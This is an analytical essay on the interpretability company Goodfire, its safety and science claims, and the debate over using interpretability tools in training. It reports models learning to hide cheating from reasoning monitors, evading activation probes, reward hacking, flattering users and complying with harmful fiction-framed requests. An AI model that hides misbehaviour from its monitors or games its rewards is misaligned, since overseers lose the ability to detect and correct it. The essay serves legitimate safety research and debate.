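Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons chosen for what they appeared to mean generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is awkward for Ho's premise, because a developer can train such a classifier without understanding the model. Neurons were more useful when an auditor didn't know in advance what to look for. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. They also helped show that most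 of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge, appear only to hide it.

The founders have their highest hopes for interpretability in science. Balsam said that narrowly superintelligent models already exist in scientific fields, and Goodfire has made learning from them one of its two main lines of work. With Evo 2, the company first looked for features that matched known biology, such as the stretches of DNA that code for transfer RNA. It then had to work out what the unmatched features were. Ho acknowledges that they might be new biological concepts or merely steps in the model's calculations.

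The founders' proof of concept comes from chess. McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, including Been Kim, searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that separated its chosen lines of play from inferior ones. They kept the concepts that a second network could learn and that human games didn't already contain. Four grandmasters tried puzzles built around these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then did better on new puzzles of the same kind. According to another *Media Monitor* from Newsroom America (2026), the players' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though it is hard to tell how completely. Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with the format.

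Chess is also an unusually favourable case. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it can supply the right answer to every puzzle immediately. Biology and physics have no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists generally want a method they can explain fully to their peers. Mario Krenn, who studies AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", though he thinks new tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

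In January 2026, Goodfire announced its main scientific result so far, a new class of biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease) for Alzheimer's. It reported finding them by studying a model built by Prima Mente. The model works on epigenetic data, which records chemical changes to DNA that affect gene activity. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

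Before doctors can use a biomarker, researchers have to show that it works on new groups of patients, preferably ones recruited by other laboratories. They also have to show that it reflects the disease rather than age or sample handling, and that it adds something to existing tests. Goodfire's announcement reports the discovery but doesn't show any of these things.

Even a validated biomarker would be limited support for using interpretability to make AI safe. Scientists can treat what they find in a model as a hypothesis and test it with experiments, so misreading the model matters little if the signal does predict the disease. But if a safety auditor misreads a dangerous model as harmless, there may be no later experiment to correct the error before the developer releases the model.

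### It can be done in time

Ho borrows the phrase "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and thinks the field can win it. He estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so there was plenty of room to grow. Sequoia's hosts asked him when people would confidently understand a neural network, and he replied that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and told them to hold him to it. But he was answering quickly at the end of a podcast, and had just joked that in 2035 he would look back at how wrong his predictions were. In the essay he says only that the timeline is uncertain and success isn't guaranteed.

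Botha suggested that the task might be endless, since models keep getting more complex. Ho replied that the tools improve along with the models. Language models write the descriptions of features, so better language models should write better descriptions. This is a good answer to the labour problem, and agents have already taken over much of the work in Goodfire's neuron study. But it means people must trust one AI system's account of another.

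Balsam and McGrath were less confident. Balsam said that Goodfire was "under no illusions that we've cracked interpretability" and that fully explaining a model would take new techniques and paradigms. McGrath said that the field still lacked its equivalent of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He would have liked to spend a million dollars training a single interpretability tool, but didn't believe he would get a million dollars' worth of information from it. If good ideas are scarcer than computing power, more investment will not reliably bring a breakthrough by a given year.

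Two of the strongest teams in the field have since moved away from the goal of full explanation. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs in March 2025, after simple probes detected harmful intent better than SAEs did. In December 2025 it announced a turn to "pragmatic" interpretability. Its researchers now start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method that might work and measure progress on a test task, instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

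Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explained that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, because fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on these tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

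Anthropic's 18 months run out in the middle of 2028, the year Ho named, and neither team is planning on a complete solution by then. Both teams know the problem well, so their decisions count against his forecast. The decisions don't prove that full understanding is impossible, because both teams were choosing how to spend limited time. Anthropic changed course seven weeks after Cammarata's essay and ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their favourable results on neurons.

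If powerful AI is as close as Ho believes, that is a reason to put partial tools first. Goodfire's own monitors are such tools, and they can be worth buying even if nobody ever explains a whole network. But the company's stated aim, to specify exactly how an AI system behaves in a way that carries over to new situations, needs much more. Goodfire hopes to get there partly by changing how developers train models.

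## Using interpretability during training, and the dispute about it

In February 2026, Goodfire published McGrath's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which sets out the company's plan for training. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and decide whether it should. He calls this intentional design and compares the change to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering.

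Intentional design differs from several techniques that sound similar. It changes a model's weights, so the effect lasts, whereas steering, as Ember did it, leaves a finished model's weights alone. Filtering data usually removes whole examples, including anything useful in them, but McGrath wants to keep an example while preventing the model from learning one of the things it would teach. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, uses written principles to produce feedback on a model's answers. McGrath imagines a language model applying such principles within the training step, by choosing what the model in training learns from each example.

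### Splitting up a lesson

McGrath's example is a text that does simple arithmetic in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

After each example, the training software works out how much the loss (how badly the model predicted the text) would change if each weight went up slightly. The list of these answers is the gradient, and training moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The procedure that computes the gradient, working backwards from the output through the layers, is called backpropagation, or backprop. It also produces a gradient for the activations in each layer, and this is what Goodfire takes apart. Each SAE feature gets a score:

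score = average over all tokens of a × (d · g)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is its strength at a token and g is the gradient at that token. The inner product d · g multiplies d and g entry by entry and adds the results, so its size depends on how closely the two align. A negative score means the feature was helping to lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it.

In a made-up example, a layer has two neurons, the arithmetic feature is (1, 0), the pirate-speech feature is (0, 1) and the passage has two tokens. At the first token, g is (−0.2, −0.5) and the features' strengths are 1 and 2, which gives −0.2 for arithmetic and −1.0 for pirate speech. At the second, g is (−0.6, −0.1) and the strengths are 3 and 1, which gives −1.8 and −0.1. The averages are −1.0 for arithmetic and −0.55 for pirate speech, so training on this passage would strengthen both features.

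In its real example, Goodfire also found features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So". Because the features have labels, a user could write "stop talking like a pirate", and a language model could pick the lessons to drop. McGrath admits there are easier ways to solve this toy problem, such as generating arithmetic without pirate speech, and calls this way of reading gradients "somewhat hacky".

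The SAE also misses some features and mislabels others, so a model can learn things that the scores don't show. McGrath adds that features may change meaning during training, which would make the labels out of date.

### Why deleting the pirate feature fails

If a developer removes the pirate part of the gradient, turning (−0.2, −0.5) in the example above into (−0.2, 0), training can still teach the model pirate speech. The text is still full of it, so any change that makes the model more like a pirate still lowers the loss. Components that support pirate speech exist all over the model, and if the developer blocks one, training strengthens another. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop".

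The alternative is to change what lowers the loss. In a March 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, he and Balsam gave the example of inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed. If a training environment makes reward hacking possible, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is fine, and removes this instruction afterwards. Because the model has permission to hack, it isn't learning to ignore its instructions when it does. By the same logic, a developer could tell a model to talk like a pirate while it trains on the pirate texts. The instruction would account for the pirate speech, so the model would be less likely to learn it as a habit.

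In his essay, McGrath mentions algorithms that can select lessons from a gradient, but he doesn't describe them. He said in the interview that Goodfire holds back some work for commercial reasons and so that it can retreat if a technique turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to judge intentional design mainly by Goodfire's published work on hallucinations and on preference data, and neither project picks features out of a gradient.

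### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire presents the paper *Features as Rewards* as its first concrete demonstration of intentional design. In the paper, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, invent fewer facts.

The researchers asked Gemma for long factual answers on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked about five million claims in the answers and found 23% unsupported. The researchers then trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini's verdicts. Two detect hallucinations, one by finding each factual claim and the other by predicting whether Gemma made it up. The other two grade Gemma's responses to false claims, one for corrections and one for retractions.

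The researchers then trained Gemma with reinforcement learning. When the detecting probes flagged a claim, the software prompted Gemma in a separate context to maintain, correct or retract it. The grading probes scored the reply, which also had to pass checks that it was readable and specific. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the reply, not those of the model in training, so the model could raise its score only by writing a different reply.

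The original Gemma made about 17.5 false claims per answer, out of roughly 64 claims. After training, it made about 15.8. When the researchers also ran the detecting probes and inserted Gemma's corrections into its answers as it wrote, the number fell to 9.6, apparently because having those corrections in the text made further errors less likely. Subtracting the errors that Gemma successfully corrected or retracted brought the total reduction to 58%, of which 10 percentage points came from the training, 35 from inserting the corrections and 13 from the errors they fixed.

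The headline figure is therefore for Gemma with a monitor attached, choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The original Gemma, with the same monitor and a single attempt, reached about 31%. Training clearly helped, but most of the benefit appears only while the monitor is running. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini search the web each time.

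The side effects were mostly small. Gemma's scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by a point or less, and its score on the tenth, a general knowledge test called MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Its answers contained about as many factual claims as before, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. In about 3% of the answers with inserted corrections, a bad correction derailed the rest of the answer. In one, Gemma wrote that it had never heard of the court case it was describing, then kept describing the case and retracting what it had written.

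The paper's detailed results also show a less obvious drawback. When the detectors wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it more than a third of the time, but the trained model, which got no reward for keeping a claim, almost never did. This happened about once per answer, and the 58% figure accounts for it.

The probes still worked after training. The detectors caught about 61% of the false claims in the trained model's ordinary answers, compared with 62% in the original's. This is limited evidence, because the training never rewarded Gemma for avoiding the detectors. The grading probes are a better test, because Gemma was trained to score highly on them. They identified good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and from the frozen copy's. McGrath said in the interview that when Goodfire pushed the training too hard, Gemma began producing nonsense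 before it learned to fool the probes. The paper acknowledges that more training might change the result.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

Goodfire's other main project deals with preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers, one marked as better. Training on this data makes a model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to predict what a model would learn from the data before training on it. Goodfire calls the method predictive data debugging.

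The researchers run both answers through the model and use an SAE to see which features are active in each. They group features into concepts and pairs of answers into topics, and then calculate for each concept and topic:

Δ = average of u within the topic − average of u elsewhere

Here u measures how much more the concept appears in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. A large positive Δ suggests that training will strengthen the concept on that topic. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because chosen answers are often longer, which makes many features look more common in them.

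The researchers tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo models. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between concepts in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). For behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. The test prompts came from Dolci, so these figures don't show how well the predictions hold for unrelated prompts.

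Training on Dolci also taught models some bad behavior. They became more willing to answer harmful requests, especially ones framed as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* also describes how the trained model flattered people who asked nonsensical physics questions, invented web links on sensitive topics, and readily wrote stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish. Ai2 pointed out that researchers knew to test for harmful requests but not for the fish stories.

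Correcting these lessons was harder than predicting them. The most reliable method for restoring safety was to adjust the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × s

Here s measures how strongly an answer expresses a concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers strengthened refusals by using a negative λ, which encourages the concept instead. This worked fairly consistently on Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In earlier work on an older Olmo model, Goodfire reduced a harmful behaviour by 63% by removing examples that a probe had flagged, and by 78% by swapping which answer counted as better. But when Bhalla and colleagues tried to correct four narrow behaviours, including the physics flattery and the fish stories, they got a statistically reliable improvement only for the invented links.

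One of their failures bears directly on the dispute about intentional design, because using an interpretability tool in training made the tool less effective. They tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model along its refusal direction while it trained on the chosen answers. Afterwards, steering along that direction had less effect. A new direction calculated from the trained model also worked less well than the original had, though the drop was smaller. Steering on the rejected answers instead worked better.

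### "The most forbidden technique"

Mowshowitz uses this phrase for training a model against the methods people use to inspect it. A detector picks up a sign of bad behaviour, such as a pattern in the activations or a sentence in the model's written reasoning. If developers penalise the sign, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by behaving badly without showing the sign. If the second is easier to learn, the model will still misbehave, but the detector will no longer pick it up.

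OpenAI has shown this happening with written reasoning. When it penalised a model for reasoning that revealed plans to cheat, cheating fell at first, but with more training it came back and the model no longer wrote about it. Other researchers have found that models can also evade detectors that read activations. Many people in AI safety therefore want to keep interpretability out of training and save it for testing the finished model. One critic on LessWrong expected Goodfire's policy to make interpretability harder overall.

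Goodfire's main reply is the frozen probe, which has experimental support. Balsam and McGrath agree that simply running backprop through the probe fails almost immediately, because the model can shift its activations in ways the probe doesn't detect. If the probe runs on a frozen copy, the model being trained would have to find wording that misleads the probe on that copy, and for Gemma, writing better corrections was easier. They told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI, a safety research group, had published a more detailed study a few days after Goodfire's. FAR.AI found several setups in which models did learn to hide, and showed that a weak probe gives a model less incentive to change its behaviour.

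Hallucinations are also an unusually easy case, because Gemini could look up the facts to check whether the probes were still right. There is no similar way to check whether a model is planning to deceive its developers. Balsam said that he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and that for some purposes it might never be right to use them.

### Separate tools for training and testing

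To avoid losing an independent check, McGrath proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs. A final test happens only once, so developers could use slower methods, such as AI agents that investigate the model at length, or "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's activations.

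McGrath acknowledges that this is still a proposal. He also recognizes its main weakness, which is that many of the best tools share assumptions about how models store information, so training that defeats one may defeat others. The refusal result is slight evidence of this risk, since the newly calculated direction had also weakened. To show that the proposal works, someone would have to train a model until one tool failed and then find the fault with a tool of a different kind.

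Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), published in the same month as McGrath's essay. He argued that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so only experiments can show whether internal signals are worse than the ones developers already use. Some properties may even be easier to specify internally, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. But he worried that retraining a probe every hundred steps or so might produce a model that no probe can read. He also doubted that interpretability was good enough yet to serve as a final test. This doubt is a weaker defence of the research now that Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on interpretability, because developers have more to lose if training spoils the tools.

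In the comments, one critic replied that the important thing is to have some detector the model has never trained against, and that activations are the last place left to look once outputs and written reasoning are compromised. The critic also expected AI companies to adopt any technique that seemed to stop cheating unless someone had already proved that it only hid the cheating. Nanda answered that such a proof would be easy to produce, and that he would probably give the job to a junior researcher. Another commenter suspected that rewards from a probe could do more harm than backpropagating through it, because a model that learns to keep its thinking from triggering one probe might escape others too. Nanda replied that he would rather do the research than guess. His reply is a good argument for experiments, but it doesn't show that companies would wait for the results.

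### Customers and commitments

The critics also distrusted Goodfire's incentives. Some thought the company could justify its Series B valuation only by helping to train the most advanced models. McGrath replied on LessWrong that the leading labs would be terrible customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any of them could develop a technique itself instead of paying for it. Nanda agreed, and doubted that a lab would pay more than about $25 million. But McGrath said Goodfire might still sell the labs monitoring tools, or a training technique that met a high enough standard.

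Months before OpenAI's unsuccessful approach to buy Goodfire, one critic thought an acquisition was the likelier route. The published description of Goodfire's current work inside OpenAI leaves open whether its tools will also shape what the models learn. The critic also objected that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret, and argued that these would make it harder to trust the company to respond to evidence of risk. McGrath wouldn't discuss the details but said the default paperwork no longer included such agreements.

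McGrath wrote that he would endorse these techniques for a frontier training run only if Goodfire found a strong solution to the train/test problem. In March he said this would require exercises in which auditors search models for problems, to show that the techniques don't make the problems harder to find. The hallucination experiment included no such exercise, so it does not meet his standard.

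McGrath's other commitment was that Goodfire is not trying to build a self-improving superintelligence, and that he doesn't want to. A critic asked how the company could then sell to labs that openly pursue one. McGrath answered that the labs were unlikely to buy, but did not say Goodfire would refuse them.
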